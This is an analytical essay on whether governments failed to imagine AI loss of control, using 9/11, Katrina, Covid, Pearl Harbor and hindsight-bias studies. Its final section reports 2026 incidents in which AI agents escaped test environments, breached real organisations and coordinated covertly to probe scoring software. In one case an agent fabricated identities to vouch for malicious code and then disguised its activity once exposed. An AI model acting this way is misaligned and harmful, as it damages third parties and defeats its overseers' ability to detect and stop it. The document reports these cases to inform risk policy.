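Susan Collins, the Republican senator who chaired the hearing, said that Pam should have been called Cassandra, after the mythical prophet whom nobody believed. The comparison is only partly right, because the officials involved believed the warning but had not received enough money or time to finish acting on it. FEMA paid for the exercise, which cost $1 million according to the Sun Journal (2005), and officials from every level of government attended. Two days before Katrina made landfall, a FEMA briefing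 stated that the storm's effects would exceed those projected for Pam.

The beliefs of more senior people are harder to establish. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, told reporters he was almost sure the Pam report had not gone to the White House. But according to *Hurricane Katrina*, the Senate committee's final report, he also said that he had warned President Bush after the 2004 Asian tsunami that FEMA lacked the resources for a catastrophe on that scale, and that he had repeatedly asked senior White House staff for more. Brown had lost his role in managing the Katrina response by the time he spoke to reporters, so he had a reason to spread the blame upwards.

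Three days after the storm, Bush said, "I don't think anyone anticipated the breach of the levees." But the Department of Homeland Security had warned of a breach in a report that reached the White House Situation Room hours before landfall, and Louisiana's planners had wanted to rehearse one. His remark shows why the loose use of "failure of imagination" can help the officials it is meant to criticise, because no particular person is to blame for a disaster that nobody could imagine. A record of refused requests and postponed meetings is more damaging because it points to decisions by named people.

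The Pam exercise also helped when Katrina came. The Louisiana National Guard used its lessons to distribute food and water, and the state health department used its ideas for assessing rescued people. Jesse St. Amant, an emergency director from one of the worst-hit parishes, called the exercise a success because it had helped local officials with evacuation. It does not explain the whole difference between the 60,000 deaths in the Pam scenario and the 1,500 from Katrina, since Katrina's centre passed about 15 miles east of New Orleans, unlike the simulated storm's.

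### The wrong pandemic

British planners made a different mistake before Covid-19. They had a large, well-documented scenario for a pandemic, but it described another disease. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry, concluded that the United Kingdom had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

The government's 2019 risk assessment contained two worst-case scenarios for human infectious disease. The pandemic influenza scenario assumed 820,000 deaths and half the population falling ill. The scenario for a new infectious disease other than influenza assumed 200 deaths and 2,000 people ill or otherwise harmed. By June 2023 the official count of deaths involving Covid-19 in the UK had passed 225,000, about a quarter of the influenza figure and more than a thousand times the figure for a new disease. Officials had therefore imagined something deadlier than Covid-19, but they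 had not planned for a disease that called for mass testing, contact tracing and long periods of isolation.

The figure of 200 came from the outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. The government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had called another event of that kind likely, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. Hallett criticised the health department for nonetheless basing its scenario on SARS alone. The choice implied to everyone who relied on the assessment that no disease other than influenza would spread widely enough to cause a pandemic.

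More than one of the three complaints applies here. Officials had conceived of a new coronavirus but did not believe it would spread like influenza. Lockdown is closer to a measure nobody had conceived of, since Hallett describes the legally enforced order to stay at home as previously unimaginable. So planners can anticipate a type of hazard and still fail to imagine what they will have to do about it.

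Officials can also believe that somebody else has done the planning. Between 2008 and 2019, successive British risk assessments stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for it, the government produced no UK-wide plan. The only plans specific to SARS or to MERS, a related disease, were interim documents from individual health agencies. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, was not satisfied that the national plan had ever existed.

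Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the planners at the inquiry. She said that it was not reasonable to anticipate and plan for everything, that the system relied on adapting existing capabilities, and that her staff lacked the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios. The limit on staff was real, and Hallett accepts that influenza was the biggest predictable threat from disease. But Hallett's main remedy is fairly modest and requires far less than planning for everything. She wants planners to consider a range of scenarios for each kind of risk, and she wants outside "red teams" to test their work by challenging official assumptions.

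Planners could repeat this mistake even after they start work on AI loss of control, for instance by assuming that every dangerous AI agent has a criminal or hostile state behind it that they can identify or deter.

### Posner's objection

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, thought that the 9/11 Commission had overstated what officials could have foreseen. In his 2004 review of its report, quoted at length in *Richard Posner on the 9/11 Commission Report*, he argued that it is almost impossible to take effective action against something that has not happened before. No terrorist had hijacked an American airliner since 1986, and months before the attacks the head of a Pentagon agency had written that the country had solved the problem of hijacking. Posner wrote that anyone who proposed costly measures against suicide pilots would have seemed insane, and that passengers would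 have resented the expense and delay. He later extended the argument in a book. *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (Anderson 2005) summarises the book as finding that there are strong limits on what governments can do to prevent such attacks, and that these limits have probably already been reached.

Falkenrath (2004), who had worked on homeland security in the Bush White House, also argues in *The 9/11 Commission Report* that the four failures do not explain how different policies could have prevented the attacks or which officials were responsible.

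The Commission had conceded some of this. It accepted that a costly change to air defences would have been hard to justify before any suicide hijacking had occurred, and it reported Clarke's admission that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had adopted it at once. Posner's objection is convincing for expensive precautions but much weaker for cheap ones, such as asking FBI offices to report suspicious flight students or deciding in advance how fighter pilots would get permission to fire. His explanation of why politicians did not act also doesn't show that they were right not to.

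If the objection holds for AI, it defends governments that decline to build a large standing capability against an event that has never occurred. It is a weaker defense of a government that has not decided who would take charge. In 2026 the British AI minister was telling journalists that breaches by AI agents were likely, so the danger was not too outlandish for an official to mention. Posner's point about hindsight is a separate matter, since nobody yet knows how AI will turn out.

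### Who makes the charge about AI

The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman made the charge explicitly in September 2026, in the week of a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. He wrote that the biggest disasters he had covered, including 9/11 and Covid-19, all involved a failure of imagination, and that he did not want to repeat it with AI. He thought that AI companies in both countries were hiding how little they understood their own models, that the Trump administration was unsuited to the sustained work that AI safety requires, and that Washington and Beijing trusted each other too little to cooperate. He wanted the two governments to work together to protect water systems, power grids and the internet, and to agree on guardrails that would stop AI systems from causing catastrophes on their own.

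Friedman's account of past disasters is weaker than his warning. He grants that government experts had prepared for 9/11 and Covid-19 "in theory", but asks how many of them had really imagined a virus that would kill millions. British planners had written down a scenario with 820,000 deaths in the UK alone. His complaint makes more sense as a claim that officials had the scenario on paper but did not really believe it could happen.

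The AI problems he goes on to describe are mostly not failures of imagination either. Companies that conceal their ignorance are being dishonest, and governments that cannot cooperate lack trust in each other. He also cites reporting that Trump dismissed fears of human extinction from AI as a "hoax" because he was afraid that a slower AI boom would crash the stock market. If that is accurate, the president had heard of the danger and had a motive for not believing in it. Friedman bases his case for planning on a remark by President Eisenhower, "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." He takes it to mean that people who have worked through a problem together adapt better when events depart from the plan. Planning could be useful in this way however likely loss of control is.

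Five years earlier, the philosopher Toby Ord had made a more specific criticism of the British system. In *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk*, Ord (2021) argued that the national risk assessment gave too much weight to recent events and too little to emerging risks and risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. His example was volcanic ash. Records from the 1700s showed that ash over Europe was highly probable, but the government added it to the assessment only in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland had caused it in 2010 and 2011. Ord proposed eight small government units for extreme risks, including one for AI. His rough personal estimate was a 1 in 10 chance that AI without human-aligned goals would cause an existential catastrophe within a century.

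Ord blamed a procedure more than the people who ran it. A rule that excludes risks for lack of evidence will exclude loss of control even if every official can imagine it. By 2021, his paper had also given officials who wanted to consider the danger a costed proposal for doing so.

### Whether the charge fits

The charge does not literally fit AI, because governments have publicly discussed the danger since 2023, and legislators in Britain and the United States have proposed powers to deal with it. Even if British emergency planners had not thought of it, their colleagues in the technology department had, and the 9/11 Commission would have called that a failure of management because the idea did not reach the part of government that needed it.

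Disbelief is a more plausible charge, at least for the period before the summer of 2026. British emergency planners appear to have ranked the danger low, but that doesn't prove disbelief. An official might accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a bounded loss of control and still put the work below flood defence, either because a plan seemed unlikely to help or because floods were certain to come. Critics who think that official wrong would have to argue about probabilities, costs and benefits rather than accuse the official of lacking imagination.

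After October 2026, the best description of the British case is that officials believed in at least part of the danger and were late to act on it. But the AI minister expected breaches by AI agents, not a bounded or strict loss of control, so even this version of the charge needs care.

Governments may still have failed to imagine the details of a response. The 1998 exercise showed that fighters could take off but that nobody had arranged how to ask the president for permission to fire, a problem that general awareness of terrorism had not revealed. A similar exercise for AI might reveal that a minister is willing to disconnect a data centre but does not know which hospitals depend on it. Public debate about whether Britain should have a kill switch does not cover such details.

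### What documents would settle it

Outsiders cannot tell from a missing plan which of the complaints is true. The internal papers that preceded it would usually show the reason.

| Complaint or defence | Comparable evidence from the past | What would prove it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody conceived of the danger | No planning for a national lockdown before 2020 | Emergency planners' scenario lists and minutes that never mention loss of control |
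| Officials did not believe it | The FAA's 1999 paper judging a suicide hijacking unlikely | A very low likelihood score, or a decision to reject the scenario as too improbable |
| Officials believed it and did not act | Louisiana's requests for a hurricane exercise and FEMA's reply that it had no more money | A serious score, followed by refused funding, a cancelled exercise or recommendations that nobody carried out |
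| Officials considered it and had good reason to rank it low | Hammond's evidence on the limits of planning capacity | A dated comparison of what a plan would achieve, what it would cost and what other work it would delay |

For Britain, the most informative records would be the scores in the technology department's register, any request to add loss of control to the national assessment, and the advice ministers received after RAND delivered its study in July 2025. If officials placed the scenario "under review" because they could not estimate its likelihood, that would be more the fault of the rule Ord criticised than of anyone's beliefs.

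The missing SARS plan shows that a statement that a plan exists should count for little until somebody independent has read the plan. Hallett could establish that the SARS plan was missing only because a public inquiry has the legal power to demand documents, and she used that power after more than 200,000 people had died. A parliamentary committee could ask to see the government's AI papers in confidence before an emergency, and publish the dates and decisions without revealing which data centres the government would disconnect.

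## How hindsight distorts judgments of neglect

Inquiries such as Hallett's begin after a disaster, so the people who run them know how events turned out, while the officials they judge did not. Two biases can make earlier neglect look worse than it was. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable once one knows it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result, even when one knows the odds the decision-maker faced. Both affect the dispute about AI, because critics take many of their examples from past disasters. An inquiry into a future AI emergency would look back at today's officials in the same way.

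### Fischhoff's experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 article, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes how he tested students in Israel for hindsight bias. The students read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Fischhoff randomly divided each set of students into five groups of up to about 20. The "before" group read only the passage. Each of the four "after" groups also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one, so three of these groups received a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the passage.

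These are the average estimates from a set of 100 English-speaking students, whom he recruited individually:

| Outcome of the war | Estimate by students who did not know the ending | Estimate by students who read that this had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
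| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, for 24 such comparisons in all. In every one, students who had read that an outcome occurred thought it had been more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to one line in the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated the line's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

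His other two experiments tested whether people can set their knowledge aside, as a fair inquiry must. Eighty students read an ending and had to answer as if they had not. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. Another 94 students had to guess the answers of students elsewhere who did not know the ending. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Neither figure was significantly lower than the original 10.8, so the instruction to ignore the outcome had little effect.

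Later studies have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found that the groups' averages differed by an average of 0.60 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12 standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists another failed replication from 2024, but its description is so similar to the Brazilian study that they may be the same.

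Studies with other designs make the bias hard to dismiss entirely. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to estimate the sugar content of foods, gave them numerical information, and then asked them to recall their first estimates. They found a close link between hindsight bias and how people updated their knowledge. If the bias is partly a by-product of learning, investigators cannot easily learn from a disaster without becoming biased.

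None of this work shows how much hindsight would change a judgement about a very rare event. The outcomes in Fischhoff's first experiment seemed between 6% and 44% likely beforehand, whereas emergency planners often deal with chances below 1%. On average, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it, though the effect was larger for unlikely outcomes. Doubling the odds would raise a 1% chance to about 2%, which still would not make a disaster look obvious.

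### Good decisions with bad results

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether a decision's result changed people's opinion of it even when they knew the odds. Twenty American undergraduates rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation to relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, although 8% of patients died from the operation. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

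A case in their second experiment, with 41 students, is closer to official neglect. A woman had a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her doctor had agreed to start treatment at once only if the chance reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. A positive result would therefore have raised her chance of cancer to only about 17%, too low to change the treatment. Since the test had costs and dangers, the doctor was right not to order it. On a scale from 30 to −30, the students rated this decision at −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and at −9.3 when she had cancer. An official who correctly decides that a plan would not help could likewise be judged more harshly if a disaster follows.

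The original sample was small, but the finding has held up better than Fischhoff's. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart case to 692 people, each of whom saw one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked had agreed that results should not count, but in the larger study only 44 people took that view, and even they rated the successful decision higher. Most people apparently think it fair to judge a decision by its result. Officials who know this have a reason to prepare for whatever they would be blamed for missing, which may not be what most deserves preparation.

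### Pearl Harbor and the problem of noise

In practice, the larger distortion may come from which warnings an inquiry examines. The standard case is the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. The first inquiry accused the two commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, of dereliction of duty. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, President Roosevelt released its report in January 1942, and people later generally agreed that this finding was too harsh. The army and navy conducted six more investigations during the war, and each service mostly blamed the other. The commanders' families were still campaigning half a century later, when the Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) recorded their complaint that the two men were scapegoats for a disaster they could not have prevented.

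In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined how a country with so much information could be surprised. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, according to the publisher's summary. She concluded that the true signals had arrived among a mass of noise, meaning information that was irrelevant or pointed somewhere else. In the autumn of 1941, for example, American codebreakers read a request from Tokyo for the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor, area by area. But Tokyo was also asking its agents about ships in other ports, though in less detail, and much of the other evidence pointed to an attack in South-East Asia, so the request was less decisive then than it looks today. Fischhoff quotes her observation that "after the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear". In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his papers on the subject, he recalls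 that her book strongly influenced his experiments.

An invented example shows how much difference unfulfilled warnings can make. Suppose officials receive 200 credible warnings in a decade, each about a different possible disaster, and two come true. A full response to any one warning costs £10 million and prevents all the damage from that disaster. Officials rank the warnings by seriousness as well as they can, and the two that come true are 15th and 60th on the list.

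An inquiry that sees only those two warnings will conclude that £20 million would have prevented both disasters. But officials could not have bought that result, because they did not know which two to choose:

| Warnings acted on | Share of all warnings | Disasters prevented | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two that came true | 1% | 2 | 0 | £20 million |
| The top 15 | 7.5% | 1 | 14 | £150 million |
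| The top 60 | 30% | 2 | 58 | £600 million |
| All 200 | 100% | 2 | 198 | £2 billion |

Officials would have had to act on 60 of the 200 warnings, including 58 false alarms, to catch both disasters. That assumes they ranked the warnings fairly well. If they had picked at random, they would have needed to act on 142 to have an even chance of catching both.

The inquiry correctly finds that a warning preceded both disasters. But the officials needed to know how often a disaster follows a warning, which here is 1 time in 100. Nobody can calculate that figure from the files on those two disasters alone.

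Now suppose that each disaster would do £400 million of damage. Acting on the top 15 warnings prevents one disaster and leaves a net gain of £250 million. Acting on the top 60 prevents both but leaves a net gain of only £200 million. The first policy is better, but it does not prevent the second disaster, and an inquiry would then find a warning that officials had read, ranked 60th and put aside.

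The example becomes less favourable to officials if the disasters do more damage or the response costs less. If each disaster cost £1 billion, acting on the top 60 warnings would gain £1.4 billion, compared with £850 million for the top 15. Officials could also skip the full response and spend £100,000 on each warning to settle who would be in charge and whom to call. Covering all 200 warnings this way would cost £20 million. It would not prevent the disasters, but it might reduce the damage. As with Posner's objection, noise is a weak excuse for not taking such cheap steps.

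### When officials act and nothing happens

Baron and Hershey remark that governments do not usually set up inquiries into policies that turn out well. Governments also seldom investigate precautions against a disaster that never arrives, so the public record contains many ignored warnings that came true and few costly responses to false alarms. The American swine flu programme of 1976 is an exception.

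In February 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine influenza, and tests suggested that the virus had infected about 200 others at the base. Scientists feared that it was related to the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole population, and President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people, but the feared pandemic never came. The government stopped the programme in mid-December after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or several hundred cases.

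The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, removed Sencer and commissioned a review from two Harvard academics, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they criticised specialists for being too confident in theories that rested on little evidence. They also thought that officials had decided more in March than was necessary. Making the vaccine was urgent, but officials could have stockpiled it and waited to see whether the virus appeared elsewhere before deciding whether to inject everybody. Nor had officials settled in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

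Sencer still defended the programme 30 years later, arguing that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little. He wasn't proved wrong just because no pandemic came, since a precaution against an unlikely catastrophe will usually turn out to be unnecessary. But the criticism about combining the two decisions doesn't depend on whether a pandemic came. If the virus had spread, a government with a stockpile and an agreed trigger could still have vaccinated people, though it would have started later and some people would have died because of the delay.

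People still disagree about whether the year 2000 computer repairs were needed. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent years checking and repairing their systems, and common estimates put the worldwide cost in the hundreds of billions of dollars. When the date came, there were few serious failures.

Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea, which started later or spent much less, also had few serious problems. Defenders reply that engineers found and fixed real faults, that less prepared countries benefited from corrections that software suppliers had already made for all their customers, and that some of those countries depended less on computers. They can also point to faults that got through. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and sent more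 than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome.

Both sides could be partly right, because some repairs may have prevented serious failures while others were a waste of money. The New Year would have been quiet whether the repairs worked or most of them were unnecessary, so it can't show who was right. Better evidence would come from the faults engineers found before the deadline and tests of what each would have done if left unrepaired. Governments that prepare for an AI emergency could face the same argument. If no emergency follows, they will find it hard to show that the preparation was worth the money unless they recorded the weaknesses it exposed.

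### What hindsight does not excuse

Hindsight bias makes people overestimate how foreseeable a disaster was, but the disaster may still have been foreseeable enough to require action. The bias therefore does not show that officials who missed a disaster were usually reasonable. An official can have been careless and still receive more blame than the carelessness deserved.

Even at Pearl Harbor, misleading signals were only part of the problem. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on strategic surprise* (2018) quotes the economist's foreword to Wohlstetter's book, which lists what contributes to a surprise. Officials can do little about some items, such as bad luck and real novelty on the enemy's part. But Schelling also lists procrastination, decisions delayed by internal disagreement, dangers that everyone assumes someone else is handling, and people's inability to act until they are sure, "which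 is usually too late". Someone could have noticed most of these faults before the attack. *Pearl Harbor*, an article by Northridge from the CIA's archives, stresses national stereotypes and wishful thinking. On that account, analysts misjudged the Japanese as well as missing the right message among the wrong ones.

Results can also be fair evidence about a decision when outsiders know little else. Baron and Hershey accept this, especially where decision-makers have a motive to mislead people about what they knew. Their experiments avoided the problem by giving the students everything relevant that the doctor knew. The public rarely has that much information when assessments are classified. A disaster is then a good reason to demand the files, but people still need to read them to judge the decision.

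The same biases can favour officials who have so far been lucky. If people rate a risky operation more highly because the patient survived, they may also rate neglect more highly because nothing has gone wrong. A period without a disaster is weak evidence that a rare danger is negligible. With a steady 1 in 100 chance of disaster each year, there is a 90% chance of getting through a decade without one. At 1 in 1,000 the chance is 99%, so ten years without a disaster barely help to distinguish the two risks. Even at 1 in 20, a decade without a disaster is more likely than not.

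With AI, the chance of catastrophe is not steady either. Today's systems can do things that those of a few years ago could not, so the lack of a catastrophe from weaker systems is little evidence about the danger from stronger ones. For the same reason, the lack of a bounded or strict loss of control up to December 2026 does not show whether governments were right or wrong to give planning a low priority.

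### Judging a decision by what was known at the time

A fairer judgement starts by fixing the date of the decision and leaving out everything that officials could only have learned later. Four questions then have to be answered from the documents of the time:

1. What did the officials know, or could they have learned by asking colleagues?
2. What did they decide, and did anyone decide at all?
3. What reasons did they record?
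4. Would those reasons have justified the same choice for a comparable risk?

The fourth question compares decisions because almost any single decision can be made to look sensible after the fact. If officials left out one danger because it had no precedent but prepared for another that also had none, the lack of precedent was not their real reason, or they applied it inconsistently. The comparison also protects officials. If they applied the same good rule to 200 warnings, a critic cannot fairly condemn them for the two cases in which it failed.

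Some well-known criticisms pass this test. Hallett's complaint that nobody could produce the national SARS plan would have been just as valid if Covid-19 had never appeared. A complaint that officials should have expected a coronavirus to shut down the country is harder to defend because it relies more on hindsight.

The British government should be judged on what it knew by 14 July 2026, when it published a risk register that very likely had no entry for loss of control. A critic should leave out the AI minister's remark that AI agents were likely to breach the country's defences, because he made it that autumn, but can cite the technology department's loss-of-control scenarios and the RAND study, which the government already had by July.

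It is less clear whether ministers considered an entry and rejected it or no department proposed one. The only reason on the public record is Jarvis's answer in February that the government treated AI as a chronic risk. That is a weak answer to the fourth question, because climate change is also a chronic risk, yet floods and heatwaves have their own entries.

Officials may have had a better reason that they did not publish, such as that a separate entry would add little to the existing cyber plans. They could defend that reason by showing that they had left out other risks on the same grounds. But they would need a record from before July 2026, since an explanation written after an emergency could also be distorted by hindsight.

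## How strong the evidence of the risk is

A British official who had to record a judgement about loss of control in early December 2026 could draw on expert opinion, several real incidents, and tests of what AI systems can do. This evidence covers the three degrees of loss of control unevenly. The incidents show that deviations happen, and the tests help to show whether a bounded case is possible. There is little evidence about strict loss of control except expert opinion.

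### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, explain their answers, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. This removes disagreements that come only from a misread question and makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague. The panel went through three rounds in late 2025.

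For each risk, the experts spread their probability across five levels of harm that it might cause by late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something harder to count, such as a global collapse of democracy. These are the average answers for four of the five risks that the panel rated most severe, on the assumption that companies and governments add no new precautions:

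| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |

The closest of these to loss of control is dangerous capabilities, which covers AI that can deceive people, attack computer systems or spread copies of itself. But this category includes both harm that criminals do with such a system and harm that the system does against everyone's wishes, so the 21.5% is too broad for an official scoring loss of control alone.

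The list of 24 also had a separate category for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, which was not among the five most severe. Even assuming that governments and companies took practical precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe above 5% for all 24 risks, but above 10% for only five, and conflicting goals was not one of them. The panel's average for a catastrophe from that cause must therefore have been between 5% and 10% over five years. That would score 4 out of 5 for likelihood on the scale Britain's risk register uses.

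An official should not copy that score directly into the register. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise what experts believe and are not tested frequencies. They also warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold. A worldwide loss of $100 billion is also far less severe than a permanent loss of control, and much of the damage might fall outside Britain.

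The confidence intervals can also mislead, because they show how precisely the study measured the panel's average, and individual answers may vary much more. If three-quarters of a panel said 5% and a quarter said 70%, the average would be about 21%, a figure nobody on the panel gave.

The answers are also hard to add up. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if no new precautions are taken. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. The panel's answers imply a lower figure because the risks overlap. A weapon built with AI, for example, could count under several headings. Even that figure may be too high, because psychologists have found that people assign more total probability to a danger when asked about its parts separately. People who agree to rate AI risks three times are probably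 also more worried than their colleagues.

The study is good evidence that many specialists take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, fair evidence of which risks worry them most, and much weaker evidence for any particular number.

### Whether such probabilities are any use

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster needs some way to justify a probability. An insurer can count similar past cases, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction. An astronomer can use a well-tested theory to calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, but nobody has such a theory for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and nobody can check how good they are at judging events that have never happened. Even after decades, the outcome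 probably won't show whether 1% or 0.01% was the better estimate.

Estimates of the risk differ widely. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Participants with strong records on ordinary forecasting questions gave about 0.4%, and months of discussion hardly brought the two groups' estimates closer.

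The objection is convincing for strict loss of control. A register entry that gave its likelihood as 2% would present a guess as a measurement. The objection is less convincing for lesser cases, because deviations have now happened often enough to count, and an estimate for a bounded case could draw partly on the record of cyberattacks and payment failures. British assessors also rely on judgement to score malicious acts, so a general rule against using judgement would remove much of terrorism from the register along with AI.

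The objection also doesn't show that the priority should be low. An unreliable estimate can be too low as easily as too high, and an official who refuses to give a number still has to decide how to rank the risk against others. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. That counts against an expensive programme that only someone who believes in a 10% chance of extinction would support, but not against every contingency plan.

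### What official reviews concluded

Reviews of published research avoid some of these problems because they report what researchers have observed. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report judged that current AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. A month earlier, the House of Lords Library had reported that experts agreed on this. It quoted the international report's earlier finding that some systems "have begun to display rudimentary versions of some oversight undermining capabilities". Experts disagreed about when, if ever, AI systems would escape control, because nobody knew how fast these capabilities would advance or whether the systems would use them.

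Those judgements predate the summer's incidents. The AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave a later one in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which Burnham cited on 30 November. Their main concern was companies using AI to build the next generation of AI. If no human had to take part, each system could build a better successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times, the letter described this prospect as "a lot closer in recent months". The directors also wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

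Inc. Russia summarises the figures behind the letter. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of Anthropic's research work substantially involved AI, but the company had not recorded any fully autonomous process for developing a new model. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

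The institute's concern applies even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to have other AI systems check them. A fault that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, so officials may learn late what the models can do.

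The directors said they did not know when progress would accelerate or by how much. A shortage of computing power or training data could slow it, and so could the inability of AI systems to interpret ambiguous results without help. Many of the figures come from the companies' internal estimates. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, adds that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, found disagreement about how far the automation could go.

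The directors described something that could happen "on the current course" but did not forecast that it will, so the letter supports a narrower claim than headlines about it might suggest. The lack of evidence that safety techniques will work doesn't show that they will fail, but it weakens one argument for leaving the matter to the companies, which is that they already know how to keep stronger systems under control.

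### What happened in 2026

The summer's incidents were more concrete. Most of them began in cyber evaluations, which test how well an AI model can attack computer systems.

The largest incident involved OpenAI. Between 11 and 13 July, its agents broke into Hugging Face from an internal test environment that was supposed to be secure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) call this covert cooperation in *AISN #79*. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scoring software worked, and METR found no sign of a larger purpose.

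Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, and then moved to contain them. The known damage was limited, but the delay is worrying because only OpenAI could have switched the agents off, and for a week it did not know that it needed to.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that dated back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, the company had misconfigured the tests, and malicious software from one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. It is unclear how soon Anthropic noticed the breaches.

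Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that the institute ran a cyber evaluation 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. It gave the agents live internet access so they could find and use their own tools, as a real attacker would, and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

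In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. It also sent files and messages to real people. A human reviewer rejected the code. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* states that staff noticed unusual data leaving their research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report's conclusion that the attempts failed and that, to the institute's knowledge, no real-world harm resulted.

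The hour began only when the staff noticed the problem, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities* reports that the most serious incident lasted 34.5 hours. Someone outside the institute read the code and publicly objected to it, and the agent responded by editing its earlier activity to look harmless.

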